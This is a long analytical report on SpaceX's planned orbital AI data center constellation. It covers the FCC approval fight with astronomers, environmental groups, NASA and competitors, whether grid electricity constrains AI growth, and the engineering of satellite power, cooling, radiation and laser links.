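The American Astronomical Society (AAS, 2026) asked the FCC to deny the application, mainly because the satellites would damage research at telescopes that have cost U.S. taxpayers billions of dollars. It expects tens of thousands of sunlit satellites to be above the horizon everywhere on Earth for much of the night. SpaceX promised to aim for satellites that are barely visible to the naked eye, but the AAS replied that astronomers had set that brightness target assuming a modest number of satellites. It added that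 no design can hide a hot data center from an infrared telescope.

AAS also wanted SpaceX, before deployment, to carry out or pay for a study of what the system would cost federally funded observatories. SpaceX had listed AAS among the groups demanding an environmental review, but AAS replied that it had not asked for one. The Royal Astronomical Society, the European Southern Observatory and the International Astronomical Union also filed comments opposing the plan, according to Astronomy's *New satellite constellations could ruin the night sky, astronomers warn*.

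Environmental groups asked for a review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. On March 6, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) filed comments by Whitehouse, Fitzgerland and Bear, *NEPA and SpaceX Orbital Data Centers* (2026), on how the law applies to SpaceX. Bear is a former general counsel of the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA.

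On July 8, PEER, Environment America and DarkSky International, which campaigns against light pollution, asked the FCC to pause licensing of orbital data centers until it had reviewed all the applications together. They argued that the harms add up, since SpaceX's satellites and Starcloud's would brighten the same sky and burn up in the same atmosphere. They relied on *Kleppe v. Sierra Club*, a 1976 case in which the Supreme Court held that an agency must consider pending proposals together if their environmental effects are cumulative. The groups added that a joint review could speed up later approvals.

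Congress excluded from NEPA federal actions whose effects are "entirely outside" U.S. jurisdiction. SpaceX argues that this exclusion covers anything a satellite does in orbit, so NEPA does not apply to satellites at all. The opposing groups have the better reading of the text, because the exclusion depends on where the effects occur, and satellites reflect sunlight onto the ground in the United States. PEER (2026) listed wilderness and Native American religious sites among the places at risk.

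SpaceX's fallback argument is harder for the groups to overcome. The FCC has presumed since 1986 that satellite licenses have no significant environmental effect, and in 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the agency's decision not to require a fuller review of Starlink's second generation. But that case concerned 7,500 satellites. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2022 that the FCC had not explained why the presumption was still appropriate for large constellations.

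SpaceX complained in March that some of these critics only pretended to want a review, since they had already demanded a denial. The July petition avoids that objection by seeking denial only until the FCC completes its review.

SpaceX was generally more polite to these groups than to its competitors. The Center for Space Environmentalism (2026) accused it of dismissing environmental concerns as "baseless fearmongering", but SpaceX had used that phrase about rival companies' estimates of collision risk. SpaceX described questions about launches and re-entries as reasonable.

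The FCC approved Starmind in November without the review the groups wanted. AAS said it was "disheartened and dismayed" (SpacePolicyOnline, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). Jan Hasselman, a senior attorney at the environmental law group Earthjustice, said that adding so many satellites would directly affect people's everyday lives, and PEER's director, Tim Whitehouse, called the approval "reckless" (Grossman, *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites*, 2026).

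### Doubts about the business

Other critics made no request to the FCC but think orbital data centers are a bad investment, at least for now. Matt Garman, who runs AWS, said in February that the idea was "just not economical" because launching a payload costs so much. Bill Ray, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, wrote that "the economics do not work", citing launch costs and the difficulty of cooling computers in a vacuum. Both quotations appear in Broadband Breakfast's *Blue Origin Submits Satellite Application for Space-Based Data Centers* (2026).

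Garman was talking about the cost of launches "today", and SpaceX's case depends on Starship lowering it, so both could be right. His company sells computing on the ground, which gives him a reason to play down the alternative, but it would also have reason to buy cheaper computing wherever the chips were. About a month after Garman spoke, Blue Origin told the FCC that orbital data centers would lower the cost of computing, so two companies that Bezos founded publicly disagreed.

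Amazon went further than Garman and described SpaceX's application as "a publicity and narrative-shaping exercise". It cited the missing detail and the requested waivers as evidence, but one would also expect both from a company that files early in the design process. SpaceX's share sale three months later gives Amazon's suspicion some basis.

If these sceptics are right, astronomers have less to fear, because SpaceX would have little reason to launch most of the satellites. But SpaceX might launch tens of thousands before learning that they were unprofitable, which would still crowd the sky.

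### Requests for conditions and more information

NASA, which relies on SpaceX to fly its astronauts, asked for more information. On March 4 it told the FCC it was unclear whether SpaceX's plans were "scalable and sustainable", because the application gave few details about how many satellites would burn up in the atmosphere and how many would move to higher orbits. NASA also said it needed a deployment schedule to plan its own launches, and warned that the satellites' lasers might interfere with sensitive instruments in space. In April it raised similar concerns about Starcloud and Blue Origin. SpaceX called NASA's comments constructive and promised to coordinate with the agency. NASA's comments overlap a good deal with Amazon's, which makes it harder to dismiss Amazon's complaint about missing details as mere rivalry.

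In *Comments on SpaceX’s Orbital Data Center Application* (2026), the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works on the sustainable use of space, praised SpaceX's safety record and did not oppose the application. But it argued that safety standards for individual satellites do not guarantee the safety of a million. If SpaceX disposed of 99% of them properly, 10,000 would not be. If each satellite had a one-in-1,000 chance of a collision, SpaceX could expect about 1,000 collisions.

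The foundation asked the FCC to deny or defer every waiver until SpaceX supplied enough technical detail to assess the risks at full scale. It also suggested licensing the system in phases, with SpaceX meeting set benchmarks before each expansion. SpaceX has promised phased deployment, but under its plan SpaceX itself would decide when to expand. The foundation also doubted that a radio regulator's usual methods suit satellites that communicate almost entirely by laser. It made similar recommendations about Starcloud and Blue Origin.

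Blue Origin was in a more awkward position because it commented on SpaceX's application on March 6 and filed its own 13 days later. By SpaceX's account, Blue Origin agreed that several operators could share low orbit but wanted SpaceX's license to state that it gave SpaceX no rights to particular orbital shells. SpaceX called this a truism and objected to being singled out. The condition would have protected Blue Origin's own plans, because its proposed altitudes lie entirely within the range SpaceX requested.

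SpaceX's response refers to "Amazon/Blue Origin", as if they were one company. Bezos founded both and owns Blue Origin, but Amazon is publicly traded. Much of Amazon's petition also applies to Blue Origin's application, which has many of the same gaps and waiver requests. On March 16, SpaceX told the FCC that Amazon's arguments were baseless. On March 20, the day after Blue Origin filed, SpaceX sent the FCC a copy of Amazon's petition and asked it to consider "the same substantive and procedural arguments" against Blue Origin.

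### The questions in dispute

The companies and their critics disagree, or would have to disagree, on eight main questions:

1. Is a shortage of electricity on the ground the main limit on AI, and how long will it last?
2. Can satellites power, cool and connect AI chips well enough to do useful work?
3. Can launch costs fall far enough to make computing in orbit cheaper than on the ground, and by when?
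4. Would orbital data centers replace enough construction on Earth to outweigh the pollution from launches and re-entries?
5. Can a million satellites avoid collisions and still leave room for other operators?
6. How bright would the satellites be, and could astronomers work around them?
7. Did the FCC have the authority, or even a duty, to consider harm to the environment and astronomy, and should it have waived its usual rules?
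8. Would delay help China, or would haste damage America's own access to orbit and its relations with European regulators?

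## Is electricity on Earth the limit on AI?

The United States has trouble delivering electricity to new data centers quickly, which is different from a shortage of electricity. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) attributes the problem more to grid connections than to a lack of power plants. This matters for the orbital companies' case because developers who face a delay can wait, pay for priority or generate their own power. A lasting shortage would leave them far fewer choices, one of which might be orbit.

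### How a data center gets power

A developer who wants grid power applies to the grid operator or the local utility. Engineers there simulate the grid in its busiest hours with the new data center attached to find which lines and substations would overload. The developer then gets an estimate of what the upgrades would cost. If it decides to go ahead, it signs an agreement and waits while the utility builds them. New power plants go through a similar process, so a data center may also have to wait for the plants that will supply it to be connected.

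Grid operators take connection requests in the order they arrive and charge little for them, so some developers file speculative requests or file the same project in several places. When one project drops out, engineers may have to redo the studies for the projects behind it. In October 2025, requests to connect data centers to the main Texas grid totaled 143.5 gigawatts, while the grid's record demand from all customers was 85.9 gigawatts. According to Works in Progress, most of the backlog is phantom demand.

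The history of power plant requests supports that view. The American Public Power Association, summarizing a July 2026 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported that developers had withdrawn 75% of the capacity they requested between 2000 and 2020, and that only 13% was running by the end of 2025. About 2,061 gigawatts of plants and batteries were still in the queue, 10% less than a year earlier. Much of that drop came from withdrawals, which exceeded 750 gigawatts in 2025. But plants that started up in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026).

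Equipment is scarce as well. Spencer and Singh (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report for the International Energy Agency (IEA), give these waits:

| What the developer needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
| Grid connection | As long as 5–10 years in many places |

Companies in a hurry build their own power plants beside their data centers, usually with gas turbines. xAI did this at its Colossus data center in Memphis before SpaceX bought the company. When the site opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of turbines.

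Generating power on site is harder on a large scale. A data center that relies on its own turbines needs spares for breakdowns and sudden swings in demand, and Spencer and Singh estimate that it has to install 30% to 70% more capacity than it uses. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, so a company that orders one now may wait as long as it would for a grid connection. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants may power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Its satellite tracking showed that only about a fifth of the American projects had started clearing land or building.

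### How much electricity data centers use

Data centers worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of all electricity. The IEA expects them to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 3%.

The American share is higher. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard et al., 2026), from Berkeley Lab, estimates it at 4.7% in 2024 and projects 11.8% by 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (EPRI, 2026), from the power industry's research institute, gives a range of 9% to 17%.

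These forecasts are close, but neither shows how much power the grid can deliver. Smith and colleagues based theirs on expected shipments of chips and servers and did not model changes in the availability of grid power. EPRI based its forecast on existing sites, construction and announced plans. Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, argues that EPRI's estimate is closer to a map of where developers want the grid to expand.

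Comparing growth rates can exaggerate the mismatch between data centers' demand for power and the grid's supply. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) reports the insurance broker Howden's finding that data centers' demand is growing by 19% a year and the grid by 2%. But data centers use only about 5% of American electricity, so 19% growth adds about 1% to total demand, or half of what the grid adds. If data centers reached 12% of consumption and kept growing at the same rate, they would need new supply equal to more than 2% of the total each year, which is more than the grid adds.

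Other customers want more power too. In Smith and colleagues' central forecast, data centers account for a third of the growth in U.S. electricity demand from 2024 to 2030, and total consumption grows by about 5% a year. Consumption last grew that fast between the 1950s and the 1970s, and it barely grew from 2005 to 2023. Even if every new data center went to orbit, the grid would still have to meet two-thirds of the expected growth.

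The strain is much greater in some places than others. Data centers already use more than 20% of Virginia's electricity, and *Powering Intelligence*, by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, projects that their share will reach 39% to 57% by 2030. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) also describes the American problem as local rather than nationwide.

Data centers have had a mixed effect on electricity prices. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for the research group Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) reports that wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose by 76% in the year to early 2026. An independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centers. But from 2020 to 2025, electricity prices often rose less than the national average in the states with the most data centers, including Virginia.

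### Water and land

Cooling water can be a real limit for a town, but not for the country. Each kilogram of water that evaporates carries away about 2.4 million joules of heat, so a one-gigawatt data center that shed all its heat this way would use about 9.5 million gallons a day. The blog post *Everything an AI Knows About AI Energy Usage* (2026) gives five million gallons a day for a large site, as much as a town of 50,000 people uses. That figure is plausible for a site of about half a gigawatt. According to the same post, Google's data centers used 355 million gallons in The Dalles, Oregon, in 2021, about a quarter of the city's water consumption. A city in that position could well run short if Google expanded.

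A hundred gigawatts of data centers cooled entirely by evaporation would consume about 950 million gallons of water a day, while irrigation on American farms consumes roughly 70 billion. Developers in dry places can use sealed cooling systems that evaporate little or no water, but these need more electricity, so water shortages can add to the demand for power.

Land is even less of a national limit. A gigawatt campus typically covers about a thousand acres, though running it on solar power takes far more land. A solar farm needs about 5 to 7 acres per megawatt of peak capacity, and in a sunny place its average output is about a quarter of its peak, so a gigawatt of steady power would take 20,000 to 28,000 acres (about 80 to 110 square kilometers). Solar farms for 100 gigawatts of data centers would cover about 0.1% of the United States. Sites with a strong grid connection and a willing local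 government are much harder to find than empty land.

### Local opposition

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against data centers in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved five complete bans, three in Ohio and one each in California and Florida, and twelve partial bans. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require extra reviews of some developments.

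By mid-November, voters had limited data centers in 46 of the year's 47 measures (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Hollis, Maine, was due to vote on December 8 on a moratorium. Voters' concerns included energy bills, land use and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*).

These lopsided results don't measure national opinion. The United States has tens of thousands of local governments, and a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where people already object to a project. By contrast, at least 37 states had tax incentives for data centers in late 2025.

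Opposition still delays projects and costs developers money. Spencer and Singh cite a count of 20 American projects, worth $98 billion, that were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects only 50% to 60% of planned capacity to come online. This opposition is probably the companies' best argument about land. Satellites have opponents too, but SpaceX needed one federal agency's permission for its constellation, while a developer on the ground has to win over one community after another.

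### What companies are building on the ground

Data center construction has continued anyway. AI data centers worldwide had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and the capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. OpenAI's Stargate project should exceed 9 gigawatts at its U.S. sites by 2029, although only 0.3 gigawatts were running in April 2026.

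SpaceX is one of the most ambitious builders of data centers on Earth. Its Colossus campus had reached 1.29 gigawatts of computing load by September 2026, according to *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center in the world. In November, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) reported in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that SpaceX had raised its target for new capacity on the ground in 2027 from 10 gigawatts to about 13. They had identified more than 9 gigawatts, including 3.6 under construction, so most of the target was still only planned.

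SpaceX used temporary gas turbines to power the expansion of Colossus while it waited for a slow grid connection. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) reported that dozens of turbines were running in September, amid fights over permits and pollution. On November 29, Musk announced that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to the Tennessee Valley Authority's high-voltage grid, which would add "almost a gigawatt" (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid*).

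SpaceX would need about 43,000 satellites of 300 kilowatts each to match 13 gigawatts on the ground. It expects to start deploying AI satellites in 2028 at the earliest, so if it keeps to both schedules, it will have built the full 13 gigawatts on Earth before it has a working constellation. This is hard to reconcile with Musk's claim that Earth can't meet AI's demand for electricity, even in the near term, without the hardship he mentioned.

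### Other ways to get power on the ground

A solar farm with batteries is the closest equivalent to a satellite, because both run on free sunlight. In a sunny place, a developer needs four or five kilowatts of panels to supply one steady kilowatt, plus perhaps 16 kilowatt-hours of batteries for the night. The extra panels correspond to SpaceX's fivefold advantage in orbit. Most grid batteries run down after a few hours at full power, so a solar farm needs many of them to last the night, and a week of cloud requires backup generators or a grid connection.

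Developers can add solar power and batteries quickly, as they have in Texas. Peak solar output on the state's main grid rose from 4 gigawatts in December 2020 to 29.8 in September 2025, and its batteries grew from almost nothing to 8.6 gigawatts.

Data centers could also use less power at busy times. Utilities build a grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest, and much of it stands idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that if American data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, by partly shutting down in those hours, the grid could recover 76 gigawatts of spare capacity. That reduction equals a complete shutdown for about 22 hours a year, and the freed capacity is close to what data centers might need in 2030. But Ostrovsky points out that operators would already be doing this if it were easy. They dislike leaving expensive chips idle, and a long training run needs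 steady power.

Grid operators can be flexible too. Texas lets a new power plant connect before the utility has finished grid upgrades, as long as its owner agrees to turn it off when transmission lines are full. Works in Progress credits this rule with much of the state's speed in connecting plants.

Developers can also build data centers where power is easier to get. A model doesn't have to be trained near its users, so a company can choose a sunny region for cheap solar power or a cold one, such as Norway, where cooling takes less energy. Epoch AI has illustrated how a company could even spread a single 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. By the end of 2025, data center companies also had agreements covering 45 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors, but the first probably won't start up until around 2030.

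### Delay or permanent shortage

Most of this evidence describes delays. A delay can justify paying extra for computing that starts sooner, because AI chips lose value while they sit without power. But the satellites have to be working before the grid connection is ready. A developer that applied for a connection in 2026 and waited five years would have power in 2031, so satellites that began operating in 2028 would give it at most a three-year head start. After 2031, it would have no reason to keep paying extra for orbital computing, and SpaceX would have to find other customers who were still waiting for power.

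If power on the ground became permanently unavailable at any reasonable price, companies would have to put additional chips in orbit or stop adding them. Endless exponential growth would eventually cause such a shortage. On current trends, Ostrovsky writes, AI data centers in the United States could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. If demand then doubled every year for ten years, it would reach about 100,000 gigawatts, roughly five times humanity's current total energy use. But companies would run out of money long before reaching that level. An advanced AI data center costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including its chips, so building that much capacity at today's prices would cost more than 30 times the world's annual economic output.

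### Chips, money or power

In late 2026, the tightest limit on AI computing worldwide was probably the supply of chips, especially the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. Spencer and Singh cite analysts' estimates that memory production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and bringing a new chip factory into operation takes about two years. SpaceX's 13 gigawatts on the ground would need about half of the world's annual memory supply. Orbital data centers would not relieve this shortage, because satellites need memory too. Musk's goal of launching 100 gigawatts a year would require about four times the current supply.

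Money was getting tighter, but construction continued. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so they would have to borrow more or draw on savings. In August, it concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

There is more disagreement about power. Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* describes energy production as a bigger constraint than chips, while Epoch AI's researchers argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. Their economic argument is good. A nuclear plant costs only a fifth to a tenth as much per kilowatt as an advanced AI data center, so a company that can afford the data center can usually afford a high price for power. But turbines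 and transmission lines take time to get at any price, so power often determines when a particular site can open. Memory limits how much computing the world can install in a year.

Electricity on Earth does not yet appear to be the limit on AI. Waits for new American power plants got shorter in 2026, and SpaceX, which has more reason than almost anyone to prefer orbit, raised its target for building on Earth. If electricity were the limit, companies would be leaving large numbers of chips unplugged for years, even after offering several times the usual price for power. Waits would be growing in places with plenty of room for solar farms, such as Texas, as well as in crowded northern Virginia, and off-grid projects would be failing because developers couldn't find sites or get permits. The votes of November 3 are a small step in that direction.

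## Can satellites power, cool and connect AI chips?

A power shortage on the ground would help SpaceX only if its satellites could do a data center's work. No law of physics prevents this, and the solar panels and radiators needed for one satellite's AI chips would be large but possible to launch. It is less clear whether the hardware can run near full power for years without repairs, and whether satellites can exchange data fast enough to train large models.

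### The satellite SpaceX is designing

SpaceX's application did not say how much power each satellite would have. In a later talk, Musk showed an "AI Sat Mini" with 100 kilowatts for its processors and a radiator of about 100 square meters. He said it was drawn to scale with a Starship rocket, which would make the satellite more than 170 meters long, according to ISS Tracker's *SpaceX offers details on orbital data center satellites*.

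The current design, AI1, is much shorter and somewhat more powerful. According to SpaceX, it has 120 kilowatts of computing power on average and 150 at peak, is 20 meters tall and has a 70-meter wingspan. Szondy puts the span at 70 to 75 meters. Musk said an AI satellite was easier to design than a Starlink because it has solar cells, a radiator and laser links but none of the "super complex antennas", Quartz reported. Leaving out those antennas does simplify the design, but AI1 has to shed 120 kilowatts of heat from its computers, which no Starlink has to do.

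That much power is about what one modern server rack uses, as Notebookcheck points out. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a rack for orbital data centers that it is designing with SpaceX. It has 72 Rubin GPUs (AI processors) and 36 CPUs, the same as Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack on the ground. Nvidia wants it to have a third of the ground rack's mass and volume, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026). That target covers only the computer, not the panels, radiators and lasers that the spacecraft must also carry.

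SpaceX would need about 10,750 AI1 satellites, each carrying one rack, to match the 1.29 gigawatts of its Colossus campus. A million of them would supply about 120 gigawatts, less than half the 300 gigawatts implied by Musk's February target of 100 kilowatts per ton.

SpaceX now gives AI1's efficiency as 70 kilowatts per ton. At that rate, the satellite would weigh 1.7 tons if the figure refers to average power, or 2.1 tons if it refers to peak power. But SpaceX told the FCC in May that each satellite would weigh 3 tons, which works out to 40 to 50 kilowatts per ton. Either SpaceX has made the design lighter since then, or it calculated power or mass differently for the two figures.

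Starlink satellites give a rough idea of what is achievable. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), Google's paper on Project Suncatcher, estimates that a Starlink V2 Mini generates about 28 kilowatts and weighs 575 kg, or 49 kilowatts per ton. That satellite doesn't carry a rack of processors or a large radiator, which a data center satellite would need. But a data center satellite could leave out the big antennas to save mass, so 70 kilowatts per ton may be within reach, though SpaceX has not yet flown a satellite that achieves it.

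### From sunlight to electricity

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume that Starlink's solar cells are 22% efficient. At that efficiency, each square meter of cells turns about 300 of the 1,361 watts it receives in orbit into electricity, so a satellite that supplies its chips with 100 kilowatts needs 334 square meters of cells. Cells fill only about 90% of a panel, so the satellite needs about 370 square meters of panels, somewhat less than the area of a basketball court.

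Yates (2023), in a presentation on solar arrays for the satellite maker Maxar, listed more efficient cells, with efficiencies of 32% and 34%. They would cut the panel area to about 250 square meters, but such cells cost far more than silicon ones, a serious drawback for a company planning a million satellites.

At its 150-kilowatt peak, AI1 would need about 560 square meters of silicon panels, or a strip 8 meters wide along its wingspan. That is more than five times the estimated panel area of a Starlink V2 Mini. A real design would need perhaps 10% to 20% more to cover pumps, lasers, electrical losses and aging cells. SpaceX has built solar panels for more than 10,000 satellites, so the panels are probably the least doubtful part of the design.

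Musk's claim that solar power in space needs no batteries is weaker. At an altitude of 600 km, where Notebookcheck expects AI1 to fly, the tilt of the Earth's axis puts part of even a dawn-dusk orbit in shadow for about three months around one solstice. At worst, a satellite would spend about 20 minutes of each 97-minute orbit in the dark. It would then need 40 kilowatt-hours from batteries to keep its chips running at 120 kilowatts, or it would have to slow them down.

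The problem is much worse in the 30-degree orbits, which held half of the satellites in SpaceX's March layout. A satellite there would pass through Earth's shadow on nearly every orbit, 14 or 15 times a day. To keep its chips running, it would have to draw about 70 kilowatt-hours from its batteries each time and then recharge them, which would require over 50% more solar panel area.

### Getting rid of the heat

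A satellite has to shed all of its chips' heat through radiators, because the vacuum of space contains almost nothing to carry it away.

People often assume that chips are easy to cool in space because space is cold. In fact, the cold does little of the work. The power that a surface radiates depends on its own temperature, according to the Stefan-Boltzmann law:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the power in watts, A is the area in square meters, and T is the surface temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity, ε, ranges from 0 for a surface that radiates nothing to 1 for a perfect radiator. Good coatings reach about 0.9.

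A radiator also absorbs heat from whatever it faces, but it absorbs almost none from a cold sky. The sky's exact temperature hardly matters, although Musk emphasized how cold it is. If the sky were at −100°C, a radiator at 60°C would lose only about 7% of its cooling power.

At 60°C, each square meter of surface radiates about 630 watts, so radiating 100 kilowatts requires 159 square meters. A flat panel can radiate from both faces, so it would need to be about 80 square meters. Pointing its edge at the Sun avoids most of the sunlight, but the faces still absorb infrared from the Earth. For a vertical panel at 600 km, each face absorbs roughly 55 watts per square meter.

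This table gives the size of a two-sided radiator for 100 kilowatts of heat, with an emissivity of 0.9:

| Radiator temperature | Heat radiated per m² of surface (W) | Panel area, ignoring absorbed heat (m²) | Panel area, allowing for the Earth's heat (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 377 | 133 | 155 |
| 40°C | 491 | 102 | 115 |
| 60°C | 629 | 80 | 87 |
| 80°C | 794 | 63 | 68 |
| 100°C | 989 | 51 | 54 |

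The heat a radiator emits rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a hotter radiator can be much smaller. The chips limit how hot it can get. Operators generally try to keep AI processors below about 90 to 100°C, because hot silicon leaks more current, makes more errors and wears out sooner. Heat flows only from hotter to colder material, so the coolant has to be cooler than the chips and the radiator's surface cooler still, at perhaps 50 to 70°C.

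AI1 would have up to 110 square meters of radiators with liquid pumped through them, TechSpot reported. SpaceX presumably means the area of a panel that radiates from both faces. Such a panel could shed the satellite's average of 120 kilowatts at about 56°C and its peak of 150 kilowatts at about 73°C, which is high but might be tolerable for short periods. If 110 square meters is instead the total for both faces, the radiator would have to run at about 114°C even at average power, which is too hot for today's chips. Musk's earlier figure of 100 square meters for 100 kilowatts also works if both faces radiate, at about 50°C.

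GeekRadar points out that a satellite with plenty of electricity might still have to slow its chips if it can't shed heat fast enough. Cooling could falter if the radiator turned toward the Sun or a pump lost pressure.

SpaceX says its satellites will reduce the power spent on cooling "by an order of magnitude", since they have no chillers or fans. That is plausible, but the saving is modest. American AI data centers use 9% to 40% more electricity than their computers do, according to figures cited by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, and cooling is only part of the excess.

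Liquid-cooled radiators have a long record in orbit. The International Space Station pumps ammonia through loops that can shed about 70 kilowatts, and TechSpot considers ammonia a plausible coolant for AI1 too. But astronauts have twice had to do spacewalks to replace a faulty pump module on the station. AI1 would have no crew to replace a pump, though it would have spare pumping loops and shielding against micrometeoroids.

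### Radiation

Energetic particles in orbit harm chips in two ways. Over the years, they leave electric charge trapped in a chip's insulating layers until its transistors stop switching properly. Engineers measure the accumulated radiation dose in rads. A single particle can also crash the processor or flip a bit, turning a 0 into a 1. These single-event errors usually don't damage the chip, but they can corrupt its results.

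Agüera y Arcas and colleagues published the first radiation tests of an advanced AI chip. They used a cyclotron at the University of California, Davis, to fire protons at Google's Trillium TPU and its host server while both were running. The main heat sink would have blocked the beam, so they irradiated the chip from below. The chip ran programs that stressed its memory and arithmetic circuits separately, as well as a complete transformer, the type of model behind most chatbots.

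Google estimated that a chip in a sun-synchronous low orbit, with shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminum, would receive about 150 rads a year, or 750 rads over a five-year mission. In testing, the chip's high-bandwidth memory first showed irregularities at 2,000 rads, almost three times the mission dose. In all the other tests, the chip kept working correctly up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose given to a single chip. Accumulated dose therefore looks manageable in Google's proposed orbit.

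Single-event errors are a bigger concern. On average, the TPU produced one undetected error about every 17 rads, which would mean about nine a year in orbit. If the chip answered one query per second, about one answer in three million would be wrong. Uncorrectable memory errors, which stopped the tests, occurred about once every 44 rads. At that rate, a chip would have three or four a year.

Errors that are tolerable in one chip add up in a large system. If Nvidia's chips had the same error rate as Google's, the 72 in an AI1 would produce nearly two silent errors a day. A customer who got a garbled answer could ask again, but a training run on 10,000 chips would have about ten silent errors an hour at that rate, and a single wrong number could spread to all the chips when they combined their results. Developers already have to catch silent errors from other causes on the ground, but Agüera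 y Arcas and colleagues say the effect of radiation on training needs further study.

Applying these results to Starmind takes some guesswork. Rubin GPUs have different circuits and memory, and a proton beam doesn't reproduce the heaviest cosmic rays. The dose also rises steeply with altitude. Google assumed 650 km, while a quarter of the satellites in SpaceX's March layout would have been in sun-synchronous rings near 1,000 km. The memory might not have a threefold margin there without more shielding, which would add mass.

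### Why training needs faster links

Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once. Each chip, or group of chips, works through its own batch of examples and calculates how the model's parameters (its internal numbers) should change. The chips then have to combine these changes before they start the next step.

For a model with a trillion parameters, the changes come to two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A Starlink laser carries about 100 gigabits per second, so sending them once would take 160 seconds. If the calculations for each step took only a few seconds, the chips would be idle nearly all the time. A link of 10 terabits per second would cut the transfer to 1.6 seconds. Developers can compress the changes or exchange them less often, but this can make training less efficient.

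Answering users requires very little communication. A thousand-word reply is about six kilobytes of text, so a 100-gigabit-per-second link could carry two million such replies a second. A large model has to be spread over many chips to answer even one question, but a trillion-parameter model fits in the memory of a single Kyber Galaxy, whose chips have fast connections inside the rack.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that each link between satellites in Google's Project Suncatcher would have to carry about 10 terabits per second, compared with 1 to 100 gigabits per second for commercial laser links. They propose to reach that rate by flying the satellites very close together.

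A laser beam spreads as it travels, so the power reaching the receiver falls with the square of the distance. Over 5,000 km, a 10 cm telescope would catch at most 1.6 microwatts. Ground data centers use equipment that sends many colors of light at once, each carrying its own data stream. With 24 colors at 400 gigabits per second each, a link between satellites could carry 9.6 terabits per second, but the receiver would need about 240 microwatts. The paper calculates that this would work at distances of up to about 300 km. Satellites much closer together could replace the one large beam with several parallel ones, with room for four at 1.25 km and sixteen at 320 meters.

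So far the team has sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction, about a twelfth of the target, across a short gap on a laboratory bench with both ends stationary.

The paper's example is a simulated formation of 81 satellites within a kilometer of its center, with neighbors about 100 to 200 meters apart. The satellites follow slightly different orbits that all take the same time, so the cluster changes shape twice on each lap and then returns to its starting pattern with almost no fuel. The Earth's bulge would gradually distort the pattern. In the paper's calculations, a small change to the cluster's shape would reduce this drift to less than 3 meters per second a year for each kilometer from the center, which thrusters could easily correct. The simulations leave out some of the smaller forces.

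### Spacing in the FCC filings

The FCC filings describe satellites spaced much farther apart. They were about 4 km apart in the densest rings SpaceX described in March, and Blue Origin's would be roughly 43 to 170 km apart.

Google calculates that all of these distances are short enough for one link to carry nearly 10 terabits per second, if the satellites carried the right equipment. So spacing alone doesn't rule out training. The lack of stable neighbors is a bigger obstacle. A satellite in a ring has one neighbor ahead and one behind, while most satellites in Google's cluster have eight close by. SpaceX's shells are only 1 or 2 km apart in altitude, but satellites at different altitudes move at different speeds. Satellites in one shell would move about 10 to 20 km relative to those in the next on every orbit, so a satellite keeping a short link to the next shell would have to switch to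 a different satellite several times per orbit.

SpaceX calls AI1's laser links "high-bandwidth" on its web page but gives no data rate. If the links are about as fast as today's Starlink lasers, each satellite would in practice be a separate small data center.

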